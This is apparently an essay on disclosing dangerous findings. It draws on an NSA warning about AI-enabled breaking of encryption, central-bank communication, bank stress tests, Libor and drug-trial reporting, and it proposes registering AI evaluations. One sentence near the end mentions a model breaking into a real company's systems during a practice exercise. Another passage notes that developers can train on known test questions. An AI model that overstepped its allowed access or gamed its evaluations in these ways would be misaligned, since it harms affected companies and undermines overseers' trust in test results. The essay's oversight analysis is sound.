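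Officials can easily defend withholding the method, but withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify because organisations need the names to decide what to replace first. Officials could answer that hostile mathematicians and rival AI developers would know where to look from the names alone. But the secret was not well kept. Soghoian describes how the programmer Filippo Valsorda studied which algorithms the NSA wanted removed and inferred an attack on widely used elliptic curves, a family of methods for proving identity and agreeing on secret keys. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken, in the cryptographer's sense. Matishak and Martin caution that the NSA's guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened. None of them is approved for US national security systems, which is reason enough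 for the NSA to want them removed.

#### What it did to Bitcoin

Elliptic curves also protect Bitcoin. Anyone who could forge its signatures could spend other people's coins, and no central authority can order every owner to upgrade. Bitcoin closed at almost $59,600 the day before the warning, according to *刚刚，OpenAI和Anthropic罕见联手声明* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. 凤凰网科技's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026) reports that it fell to about $41,400 that Saturday and lost about 25% over the week.

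Investors could believe the officials and still sell. The price of an asset depends on what buyers expect it to be worth later, so a danger several years away can lower it today. A trader who came to see a one-in-four chance that Bitcoin would become worthless would pay a quarter less for it. The fall also had other causes. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* that Bitcoin had been falling since September, and exchanges made the drop worse by closing billions of dollars of bets that traders had placed with borrowed money. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, had also told his followers to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, the other main method, was affected.

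The effect of the reassurance is easier to isolate, because prices just before and after it are available. The Rupture Brief reports that Bitcoin rose about 3%, from about $43,300 to almost $44,700, after Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Central bankers know that when an official tells people not to panic, they may wonder what the official has seen.

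#### Who decides what comes out next

The NSA's own interests add to the uncertainty. A spy agency can use a weakness until others fix it, and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these. Only people with access to classified information can answer. The NSA did urge everyone to replace the old methods, which counts somewhat against the suspicion because its own spies would also lose the use of the weaknesses on new messages. They could still use them on messages the agency has already stored.

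Soon afterwards, the NSA was considering broad restrictions on AI research into cryptography (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that researchers might need security clearances and have to show the agency their findings first, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work. The rules could keep dangerous methods away from criminals and foreign governments, but they would also let one agency decide how much the public hears about what AI can do to encryption, and when. Anthropic and OpenAI argued in their joint statement that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research. If they are right, a developer that the NSA can't ask to wait could make the next such discovery.

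## What central banks learned about speaking when words move markets

The officials who warned about encryption in December 2026 had to worry that their warning would do damage. Central banks have had this worry for generations, and some keep unusually good records of what their officials say in private. A central bank sets interest rates, lends to banks in an emergency and often supervises them. If it truthfully announces that a bank is weak, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. But if it says the bank is sound and the bank then fails, people will be less likely to believe its next reassurance.

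### How a true warning can ruin a bank

Economists usually explain bank runs with a model that Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) illustrates it with 100 depositors who each put in $1,000, giving the bank $100,000 to lend. The loans will double the money in two years but return only the original amount if the bank calls them in after one. The bank promises $1,280 to anyone who withdraws after one year and about $1,813 to anyone who waits for two.

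Twenty-five depositors will turn out to need their money early, and paying them uses $32,000. The remaining $68,000 doubles to $136,000, which pays the 75 patient depositors $1,813 each. But if 57 people withdraw early, each person who waits gets only $1,258, less than the $1,280 paid to each person who withdraws early. If 79 try to withdraw, the bank runs out of money. A depositor who expects many others to withdraw early should therefore do the same, even if every loan is good.

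Diamond points out that a newspaper story could start a run even if many readers knew it was wrong, because they would expect other people to act on it. A true story can do the same. Suppose a supervisor announces that the bank's loans will return 1.9 times the money instead of double. Patient depositors would still get about $1,723, which is $90 less than if the loans had doubled, so they have no good reason to withdraw early. But if the announcement makes depositors expect a run, they will cause one, and the bank will fail.

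False reassurance also does harm. If a supervisor praises every bank, weak or sound, people can't use the praise to tell them apart. It does nothing for the sound banks, and people will believe it even less after a weak one fails.

Deposit insurance can prevent bank runs. If the government promises to pay every depositor in full, nobody needs to rush to withdraw their money, and in Diamond's example the government never has to pay. Such a promise is a backstop, meaning money or powers ready to deal with bad news once someone discloses it. Depositors have to believe the promise, so Diamond prefers government insurance to private insurance, because a government can raise taxes while a private insurer might run out of money.

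### Bernanke's "contained"

In early 2007, more and more Americans were falling behind on subprime mortgages, home loans to people with poor credit records. On March 28, Ben Bernanke, chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, told Congress that the effect on the wider economy "seems likely to be contained" (Bernanke (2007), in *The economic outlook*). A recession began that December, and losses on mortgages helped cause the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. At a later hearing of the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Charles Schumer told Bernanke that the subprime mess had "proved to be a contagion".

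The Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings about five years later, so we can compare the testimony with what officials had said in private a week earlier. *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 20–21, 2007* (2007) records much the same view as the testimony. David Stockton, the chief forecaster, assumed that subprime trouble would spread little to safer borrowers. He cut his 2007 growth forecast by only a quarter of a percentage point, to 2.1%, though he compared himself to a nervous flier who remembers that economies, like planes, sometimes crash. Frederic Mishkin, a governor, thought the media had overplayed the subprime problem. Bernanke estimated that defaults put around $50 billion at risk, which he called very small next to the value of the stock market.

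Some officials were more worried. Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed, described a "dark scenario" in which lenders cut back, house prices fell further and the whole economy suffered. He thought it unlikely, but less unlikely than before. Bernanke said that the risk of recession had "probably gone up a bit". He did not use the word recession in his testimony to Congress, but he gave a milder version of Geithner's scenario, warning that the housing slump might prove worse than expected, perhaps because of subprime loans, and might spread to jobs and spending. The New York Fed's *Blackbook* (2007) had described the effect of subprime on the larger housing market as unclear, and Bernanke told Congress so in similar words.

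The testimony was therefore mostly an honest error. Its least candid part was an omission about Alt-A loans, which fall between subprime and prime. Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed told the meeting that these loans made up about a fifth of home-purchase lending in 2006, and that 81% of them came with little or no documentation. William Dudley, who managed the Federal Reserve's market operations, answered that the information on them was "not very good". Bernanke assured Congress that prime and fixed-rate loans were performing well, but did not mention how poor the information on Alt-A loans was. A listener could have thought that the Federal Reserve had checked the whole market.

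Officials also chose their public wording with investors' reactions in mind. Dudley warned that a more neutral statement would lead investors to expect earlier interest-rate cuts. He added that keeping the old wording after the committee had changed its mind could damage communication. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2007), released at the end of the meeting, moved partway toward neutral wording. It mentioned an ongoing adjustment in housing but not subprime mortgages.

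The transcript is good evidence of what officials believed, but it isn't a perfect record of their private thoughts, because they knew the public would eventually read it.

### Two stress tests

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether its capital would cover the losses. Capital is, roughly, the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Supervisors had traditionally kept their examinations of banks secret, but in the spring of 2009, when the public doubted nearly every large American bank, they published the stress test results.

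According to Bernanke's *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), more than 150 examiners, economists and accountants from three agencies took part in the assessment. They tested the 19 largest banking groups against a recession that would deepen through 2010. The aim was to give banks enough capital to survive the losses from such a recession and keep lending (Federal Reserve, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, 2009). Ten of the 19 fell short, by a total of about $75 billion.

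The government had announced in advance that any bank unable to raise the capital it needed privately could get it from the Treasury. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by Congress's auditors, records that nine of the ten banks raised the money privately. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, got public money from another rescue programme, so the programme set up for the test closed without spending anything. Like deposit insurance in Diamond's example, it was useful mainly because people knew it existed.

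European supervisors published the results of their own bank stress test in July 2010, as investors were losing confidence in the debt of several governments. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) coordinated the test, and national supervisors checked the calculations of the banks in their countries.

| | United States, 2009 | European Union, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 |
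| Share of the banking system's assets | About two-thirds | 65% |
| Banks that fell short | 10 | 7 |
| Capital they needed | About $75 billion | €3.5 billion |
| Public backstop | One federal programme | Varied by country |

CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) describes the result as a sign of "rather strong resilience", but also lists several reasons for caution. The banks' capital included about €170 billion from governments, and the test did not directly examine whether a bank could keep paying out if depositors and lenders withdrew their money. The Bank for International Settlements' *EU bank stress tests* adds a criticism that mattered more as the debt crisis grew. Because the supervisors did not consider a government default, they assumed no fall in the price of most of the government bonds that banks owned.

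#### How two Irish banks passed

Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland both passed the stress tests. AIB passed by €352 million, and its shares rose as much as 5.4% on the news (The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests*). But RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that the result assumed AIB would raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year. If the test counted that whole sum, a 5% shortfall would have been enough for AIB to fail.

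Four months later Ireland asked the International Monetary Fund and its European partners for a rescue, and in December the state took control of AIB. DW's *Stress tests* (2010) reports that by then some people dismissed the tests as a "placebo" for the market. The test had not covered Anglo Irish Bank, which the state already owned and which had even larger losses.

There is decent evidence that this was not deliberate false comfort, although it looks that way. Patrick Honohan, the governor of Ireland's central bank, said before the results came out that the two banks had already passed a harsher Irish test that spring (The Irish Times' *Stress tests conducted on AIB, BoI*). He probably believed they would cope. His later speech, *Address by Governor Patrick Honohan*, describes how the central bank had to fund the repayment of departing depositors and bondholders, especially in early 2009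 and late 2010. A test that left out withdrawals could not have measured that danger. CEBS had disclosed this limit, though few people who read "7 of 91" will have studied the caveats.

America had a backstop, but so did parts of Europe. The Bank for International Settlements notes that some European countries had arranged public funds before the results, and others promised them. Ireland's trouble was that investors doubted the government's own ability to pay. Honohan thought the bank debts could have been manageable if the government had still been able to borrow cheaply.

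The American success is also easy to overstate. Share prices had begun to recover in March 2009, two months before the results. Much of GAO's evidence that the test restored confidence comes from interviews with banks, credit rating agencies and the regulators themselves. The Federal Reserve also gave each bank an initial result and later made adjustments, which could have been corrections or concessions. Still, the test's scenario was fairly tough. In most categories of lending, losses in 2009 were well below half of the two-year losses the test had assumed, although credit cards did slightly worse.

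### When publishing results helps

The American test may have worked less because of the numbers than because supervisors had made commitments that kept them from quietly letting a weak bank off. Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks’ Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, note that supervisors announced in advance what a bank needed to pass, what a failing bank would have to do, and what the supervisors themselves would do about it.

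Goldstein and Sapra favour disclosure on balance, but they describe four ways it can do harm. One is that it can stop banks from insuring each other. Suppose two banks each need assets worth at least 1 to avoid a run. One will have assets worth 1.3 and the other 0.9, but nobody knows which is which. If they agree to share, both end up with 1.1 and survive. If a supervisor publishes the values first, the stronger bank refuses to share and the weaker one fails.

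In a crisis, saying nothing can be just as bad. If three banks are worth 1.2, 0.8 and 0.7, and each needs 1 to survive, sharing can't save them all because their average is 0.9. Publishing all three values saves only the first. But if the supervisor reveals only that the third bank is in the weak group, the other two average 1 and can both survive by sharing. On this reasoning, a supervisor should disclose nothing in good times and just enough in bad times to get banks dealing with one another again.

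The second harm is that managers prepare for the test. A bank may choose loans that look good on the test date over loans that would earn more in the long run. If banks know the supervisor's exact formulas, they may also copy them instead of assessing their own risks, and then they would all miss the same risks. Goldstein and Sapra therefore advise against giving banks the full model.

Publication can also start a run, as in Diamond's example, because depositors pay too much attention to a number that they know everyone else has seen. And it can leave supervisors less well informed, because they learn from market prices. In November 2008, a collapse in Citigroup's share price helped persuade the US government to provide guarantees on $306 billion of assets. Traders who expect the government to publish its own figures have less reason to look for information themselves, so the government may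 learn less from prices.

For these reasons, Goldstein and Sapra would prefer supervisors to publish totals for the banking system rather than results for each bank. If supervisors publish individual results, they say, they should include details of each bank's loans so that outsiders can make their own calculations, and should announce a credible remedy alongside any bad news. In *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti objected strongly to the Federal Reserve's plan to withhold individual results from a special test during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020. They argued that disclosure was the main point of such tests. Totals would have been little use to someone deciding in 2010 whether to keep money in AIB.

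### Libor and the cost of looking weak

Banks can give false comfort without a supervisor's help. Until recently, loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on Libor, the London interbank offered rate. Each working day, a panel of large banks stated the interest rates at which they thought they could borrow from other banks. The organisers dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the answers, averaged the rest and published every bank's answer alongside the result.

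A high answer suggested that other banks considered the borrower risky. In September 2007 journalists noticed that Barclays was giving higher answers than its rivals and asked whether it was in trouble. British regulators later found that Barclays managers, worried about such coverage, had told staff to lower the answers. In April 2008 a Barclays employee admitted to a New York Fed analyst that the bank's answers were not honest, because honest ones would have drawn unwanted attention. Barclays agreed in June 2012 to pay about £290 million to British and American authorities. The penalty also covered requests by traders for higher or lower answers that would profit their own bets.

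The employee's admission leaves little doubt that this was shading, although there was some real uncertainty. At the worst of the crisis, banks hardly lent to each other for months at a time, so even an honest answer was partly a guess.

As in Stein's model, understating borrowing costs doesn't help a bank much once every bank does it. If every bank on the panel understates its cost by 0.2 percentage points, none looks safer than the others. But Libor also falls by 0.2 points, and someone owed interest at that rate on $1 million loses $2,000 a year.

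This episode reflects poorly on central bankers. In June 2008 Geithner sent the Bank of England proposals that included removing banks' incentive to misreport, but the public did not learn what the Barclays employee had said until 2012. In October 2008 Paul Tucker of the Bank of England spoke by phone with Bob Diamond, a senior Barclays executive. According to Diamond's note of the call, Tucker said that Barclays' rates did not always need to appear as high as they had recently. Another executive took this as an instruction to lower them, but Tucker told Parliament that he had not meant it that way.

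From 2013, Libor's organisers waited three months before publishing each bank's answers, so that a bank could be frank without causing immediate alarm. Regulators then replaced Libor with rates that were calculated mostly from actual loans and no longer relied on banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs.

### Does more openness make people better informed?

In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin gave the best-known argument against openness. In their model, each person wants to judge the economy correctly but also wants to act like everyone else, like a trader who must later sell to other traders. Everyone has some private information and hears the same public announcement. The announcement helps people predict each other, so they give it more weight than its accuracy deserves.

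The weight on the announcement is

α / (α + (1 − r)β),

where α is the precision of the announcement, β is the precision of a person's private information, and r is the importance of matching others, from 0 to 1. Precision is one divided by the average squared error. If people cared only about being right, r would be 0. An announcement a tenth as precise as private information would then get a weight of 9%. If r is 0.75, it gets 29%. People's average squared error is then about a third *higher* than if the central bank had said nothing.

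Lars Svensson, an economist who later helped run Sweden's central bank, replied in 2006 that the same model mostly supports openness. When r is 0.75, an announcement is better than silence if it is more than half as precise as private information. If the two are equally precise, the announcement cuts the average squared error by about a third. In this model, an announcement at least as precise as private information is better than silence however much people want to match each other. Central banks employ hundreds of economists, so Svensson considered equal precision a cautious assumption.

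Svensson's reply is convincing for a central bank's ordinary forecasts. Morris and Shin's worry has more force when an official knows little but has a large audience, which was roughly Bernanke's situation with Alt-A loans.

#### What publishing the transcripts did

Openness also affects the people who speak. Until 1993 most members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee believed that staff erased the meeting tapes after writing the minutes. That October, under pressure from Congress, they learned that staff had kept typed transcripts going back to the 1970s. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

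Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used this surprise as a natural experiment in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They compared how members talked when they thought nobody would ever read their words with how they talked afterwards. The researchers used a computer program to sort the words into topics, and measured how many topics each member covered and how closely each followed the chairman, Alan Greenspan.

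Because much else changed in the 1990s, the researchers compared newer members with experienced ones instead of relying on a simple comparison of before and after. Newer members have more of a reputation still to make, so publication should affect them more. After 1993, they did cover more topics and cite more data when the committee discussed the economy, which suggests that they prepared better. When it discussed interest rates, they joined in less and kept closer to Greenspan's topics. Hansen and his colleagues also measured how much each member's topics later appeared in what others said. Newer members gained influence by this measure, and the researchers concluded that the benefit of preparation probably outweighed the harm of conformity. The measure tracks only what members talked about, so it can't show whether the committee set better interest rates.

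### What carries over to AI

A backstop is the most useful of these ideas for AI, though it often needs to provide something other than money. When Anthropic gave software companies early access to Mythos, the companies could repair flaws before disclosing them. A hospital that learns its AI system leaks records needs a replacement or a way to work without one. Governments could prepare for such cases by keeping technical teams on call and agreeing in advance who may order a system offline. But backstops have a drawback familiar in banking. Diamond warns that guarantees can encourage carelessness if regulation is poor, and an AI developer that counts on someone else to fix its failures may test less.

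Scheduled reports would deal with timing, one of the easiest ways to shade a claim. The Federal Reserve's committee normally meets eight times a year, on dates announced well ahead, and publishes a statement each time, so investors learn nothing from the fact that it has issued one. An AI developer that published risk reports on fixed dates could not hold back a bad result until after a funding round, although urgent dangers would still need to be reported sooner.

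Releasing full records after a delay could settle some of the disputes over redaction. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence is that rivals could use it, which becomes less of a concern as the evidence ages. A five-year delay would be far too long, since ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026, but Anthropic could agree to release the evidence after a year or two. Staff might prepare their safety arguments more carefully if they expected outsiders to read them. They might also argue less freely, as the newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee did, or have the real discussion off the record.

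The advice to keep a supervisor's model secret applies directly to tests of AI systems. A developer that knows the questions can train on them, so an outside tester should keep some secret.

The comparison between central bankers and AI executives is weakest on motive. Bernanke had a reputation to protect, but his salary did not depend on bank shares. A chief executive who plays down a model's faults or plays up its abilities may be worth millions more the same day. A developer judging its own safety is more like Barclays judging its own creditworthiness than like the Federal Reserve. Officials face such pressures too. The national supervisors who checked Europe's banks in 2010 worked for countries that would have to pay for any rescue.

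Belief also matters much less to whether an AI system is dangerous than to whether a bank fails. A bank with good loans survives if its depositors think it will, so there is at least a case for reassuring them. A model that can break into a power station is no safer because people trust it. A developer that depends on its next funding round resembles a bank in that each investor wants to know whether others will keep investing. But that is a reason for the company to keep more cash, and a poor excuse for hiding a fault from the people it could hurt.

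A central bank can stop a run by lending banks as much as frightened depositors want to withdraw, because it creates the money itself. Nobody can do anything comparable for a dangerous model. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but once people have downloaded copies, no announcement or sum of money will bring them all back. Any backstop for such a model therefore has to be ready before its release.

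## What drug companies left out, and what made them disclose more

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its main trials, including the failures. The FDA also receives each trial's plan before the trial begins, so the company can't later hide the trial or change what it was meant to measure. Researchers who obtain these files can compare what a company knew with what it told doctors and investors.

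### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, and his colleagues looked for a journal article on each of the 74 trials in the agency's files on 12 antidepressants.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article made the trial look positive | No article |
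|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have thought 48 (94%) had gone well. FDA reviewers thought 38 out of 74 (51%) had.

Doctors who relied on the articles also had reason to think the drugs were about a third more effective than the full files showed. The effect size, which is the difference between drug and placebo divided by how widely patients' scores vary, was 0.41 in the articles and 0.31 in the files. If scores on a depression scale typically vary by 10 points, patients on the drugs improved by 4.1 points more than patients on placebo according to the articles, and by 3.1 points more according to the files.

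Turner and his colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back the missing articles or journals had rejected them. Editors like positive results, and researchers learn little from some failed trials, such as those in which an established drug also failed to beat placebo. Editors' preferences are a weaker explanation for why 11 trials were published with better results than the FDA had found.

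In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journal articles reported all 15 positive trials as positive and seven of the other 15 (47%) as failures. For the older drugs, articles had reported 4 of 37 such trials (11%, by a slightly revised count) as failures. The articles on the newer drugs exaggerated the effect size by 0.05, half as much as those on the older drugs. When the researchers counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration disappeared.

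Most of the improvement came from the two newest drugs, whose makers openly reported all five negative trials. For the other two drugs, only two of ten were reported openly. A policy change at a couple of companies could therefore explain much of the difference.

Two of the trials that Turner and colleagues did not count as open had been published together in one journal article. Neither had shown a clear benefit by the method chosen when it was planned. The article used a different method to account for patients who dropped out, and its summary reported a significant benefit. The separate, disappointing results appeared on the fifth page of the results section. Many statisticians now prefer the article's method, so there may have been a good reason to use it. But a doctor who read only the summary would not have learned that both trials had failed by the method originally planned.

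### What rejected companies told investors

When the FDA won't approve a drug as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter listing its reasons. The FDA long treated these letters as confidential, so investors had to rely on the company's press release. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 letters with the press releases that followed. The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015) reports that 11 letters had no press release, and another 13 had a press release that matched nothing in the letter.

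The FDA gave 687 reasons in the letters, and the press releases mentioned 93 of them, or 14%. Companies left out about 85% of the FDA's concerns about safety and effectiveness. The FDA asked for a new clinical trial in 32 letters, and 13 of those companies didn't mention the request. Seven letters reported that more patients had died on the drug than in the comparison group, but only one press release mentioned the deaths.

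The 14% figure slightly overstates the problem because the average letter contained 11 reasons, some too technical for a press release, and the count gives a labelling dispute as much weight as a death. Lurie's team also worked for the agency whose decisions the companies were describing.

A request for a new trial, however, can change what a company is worth. Suppose a drug will be worth $1 billion on approval, and investors discount future money by 10% a year. If the company only has to fix its factory, which takes six months and has a 95% chance of satisfying the FDA, the drug is worth about $900 million today. If it must spend $100 million on a three-year trial with a 60% chance of success, the drug is worth about $350 million. If a press release says only that the company "will work with the FDA to address its comments", investors can't tell which situation the company is in.

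Companies disclosed even less when the FDA refused to review an application. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that applicants disclosed only 16 of 103 such refusals and 5% of the reasons. Dye's model offers one explanation. Investors usually know roughly when to expect a final decision on a drug, so they notice if the company says nothing. Fewer are waiting for a refusal to review the application. Some applicants may also have been private companies with no public shareholders to inform.

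### Publishing the letters

The FDA considered releasing the letters in 2010 but dropped the idea after companies objected that the letters contained confidential business information. *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by the head of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, quotes a later commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, as saying the real obstacle was the staff time needed to black out trade secrets.

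In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters rejecting drug applications and accused companies of often misrepresenting its reasons. All the letters concerned drugs it had since approved, and FDA Law Blog's *Radical transparency or radical redundancy* (2025) pointed out that most were already public. In September the FDA added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications, which were more useful to investors, and promised to release new letters promptly.

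If a company softened the FDA's reasons for rejecting a drug, the published letter could now contradict it. Debevoise's *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026) warns that shareholders could use any mismatch between a company's statements and the letter in a lawsuit. When the FDA turned down a drug from Disc Medicine in February 2026, the company published the letter alongside its own announcement. BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reports that analysts think companies have generally become franker. One of them, Ritu Baral of the investment bank TD Cowen, recalled a company that used to insist it needed more clarity about what the FDA wanted. When she obtained the letter and the minutes of the company's meetings with the FDA, she found that the agency had been clear throughout.

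Baral had not seen anyone measure the change, and analysts who want more information may be inclined to praise a policy that provides it. Someone could repeat Lurie's comparison on letters sent before and after September 2025, but the newer sample would be small because the FDA keeps interrupting the policy.

The FDA stopped releasing rejection letters in April 2026, after an unnamed company complained that they exposed confidential information. It published 14 more on July 10, and Fierce Biotech reported soon afterwards that the agency had proposed a rule to formalize the policy. But in November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the releases seemed to have stopped again. Marty Makary, the commissioner who introduced them, had left in May. A company that receives a rejection letter now doesn't know whether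 it will be made public, so the company has less incentive to be frank.

The companies' complaint about trade secrets is reasonable, and the European Medicines Agency handles it better. A company must justify each passage it wants redacted, and the agency decides. The agency also usually publishes a readable account of why it refused a drug. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) describes a proposal that the FDA adopt similar rules, with a deadline for publishing each letter and a short neutral summary when redactions make it unreadable.

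Publishing the letters may also change their content. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that FDA staff will write them differently once they know the public will read them. FDA staff might be more careful but less blunt, like the Federal Reserve's newer committee members.

### Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs, in 1999. It compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. People on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems but more heart attacks: 17 had one, compared with four on naproxen.

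The article left out three more heart attacks among the Vioxx patients. In 2005 the journal's editors revealed that at least two of the authors had known about them more than four months before publication. The authors replied that they had set a cut-off date for heart problems in advance, and that the three cases fell after it. But the cut-off date for stomach problems, where Vioxx did well, was a month later, and the article did not disclose the difference.

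The three cases raised the ratio only from about 4:1 to 5:1. They did more to weaken another claim in the article, that the extra heart attacks were confined to people who should already have been taking aspirin for their hearts, because none of the three patients was in that group.

Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting people's hearts, not to Vioxx harming them. This had some basis, since naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, and Merck said its earlier comparisons of Vioxx with placebo had shown no danger. But naproxen would have had to protect the heart much better than aspirin does. In March 2000 Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, had written to colleagues that the heart problems were "clearly there" and seemed to come from the way the drug worked. Merck said he changed his mind after seeing more data. If so, he at least believed the company's later reassurances,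 though they were wrong.

The FDA knew about the three heart attacks by October 2000, before the article appeared, and the following February it put the fuller figures on its website, where doctors and investors could see them. But doctors mostly read journals, and the journal that published the article sold more than 900,000 reprints of it, most of them to Merck. In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter for minimising the heart findings in its marketing. Merck's shares fell by about 7% over several days, then recovered by early October.

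Most investors seem to have accepted the naproxen theory until September 2004, when a Merck trial contradicted it. The trial, which tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon, found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, with the difference emerging after about 18 months. Naproxen could not explain the result, because the trial compared Vioxx with placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30 and lost 27% of its market value that day, or about $27 billion.

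Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits from patients and their families, without admitting fault. It later paid $950 million to American authorities over its marketing and $830 million to shareholders. Together, these payments were less than three years of Vioxx sales, which were about $2.5 billion a year, and the drug stayed on the market for almost four years after the article. Merck gained somewhat less from its decision than this comparison suggests, because sales are not profits and some people would still have bought the drug with a clear warning about heart attacks.

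### Choosing the measure before seeing the results

Large trials measure many things, which gives researchers many chances to find a benefit. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure. If a trial uses ten unrelated measures, the chance that the drug appears to work on at least one of them is about 40%. Even an honest researcher may then believe that this result is the important one.

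Trial registration is meant to prevent this. Researchers file a public record of the trial, including its primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge it. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it until leading journals said they would not publish unregistered trials. The number of registered trials then rose by 73% in five months of 2005. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for most drug trials beyond the earliest stage. It also required their sponsors to post results, normally within a year of finishing.

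Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied whether registration affected the results of 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

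Kaplan and Irvin then checked what the later researchers could have claimed if they had been free to choose their measure of success. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on another heart-related measure. Adding these to the two successes would give at most 14 out of 25, or 56%. That is almost exactly the earlier rate, and it is the study's best evidence that registration mattered.

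Kaplan and Irvin warn, though, that comparing one period with another can't establish the cause. Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less room to help. The institute had also become more involved in running trials. But about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, so tougher comparisons don't explain the fall.

Another reason for doubt is that 18 of the 25 later trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list started before the registry opened in 2000, so registration can't have shaped how researchers planned them. It could only have stopped researchers from switching to a more flattering measure at the end.

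#### Deadlines that few sponsors feared

The 2007 law lets the FDA fine sponsors $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, when they report trial results late. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre published a study of more than 4,200 trials that were due to report under the law. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of the trials and had met the deadline for 41%. Turner and colleagues noted that by 2022 the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines but had not done so.

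Drug companies met the deadline more often than universities did, although companies have more money at stake. Much of the lateness is therefore probably neglect, such as when a research team breaks up before anyone fills in the form. Results are missing outside the United States too. *Stem cell therapies for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* (2026), a worldwide survey of trials for one lung condition, found outcomes for only 44% of the completed trials, not all of which fell under the American law.

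The FDA gets much fuller results for its own reviews because it can refuse to approve the drug. Journals had similar power over researchers who wanted to publish.

### Registering tests of AI models

AI developers could register their evaluations too. Before running a test, a developer would file the model version, the test, the tools and number of attempts the model would get, and the score that would count as crossing a capability threshold. It would then send every result to an outside body with the power to publish it. If a developer registered safety tests in ten languages but published only nine good results, someone would ask about the tenth. The record would also show how many benchmarks a company ran before it chose three for a launch post.

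Cheating would be easier for AI developers than for drug companies. A drug trial takes months or years and needs hospitals, ethics committees and patients, so it is hard to run one in secret. A developer can test a model in an afternoon and register the plan after seeing the score. An outside tester could prevent this by keeping the questions secret until the developer has registered its plan. For tests that only the developer can run, inspectors would need access to its computer logs.

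Trials of heart drugs can count deaths, but AI tests have no such fixed endpoint. A model may fail a hacking test with one set of instructions and pass it with another, and developers sometimes revise what their thresholds mean, as Anthropic did before its August 2026 risk report. Registration could allow such changes but require developers to report results under both the old and new definitions, so readers could see whether the change affected the answer.

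Registering only the planned measure would also miss unexpected results. One of the Vioxx trials concerned the stomach and the other the colon, and the danger to the heart appeared among the side effects. American rules now require sponsors to post side effects along with the planned results. An AI registry would need the same rule for dangerous behaviour that a test wasn't designed to find, such as a model breaking into a real company's systems during a practice exercise.

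Drug-reporting deadlines would be too slow for AI models. A drug stays the same molecule for decades, while a frontier developer may replace its best model within a few months. Results filed a year later, as the 2007 law allows, would describe a model that few people still used. Developers could instead register one standing set of tests, run it on every new version and file the results before release. Keeping the set fixed would also make it harder to drop a test as soon as a model does badly on it. Testing every version would add to the cost of small updates, so the rules would have to define how much a model can change before it needs testing again.

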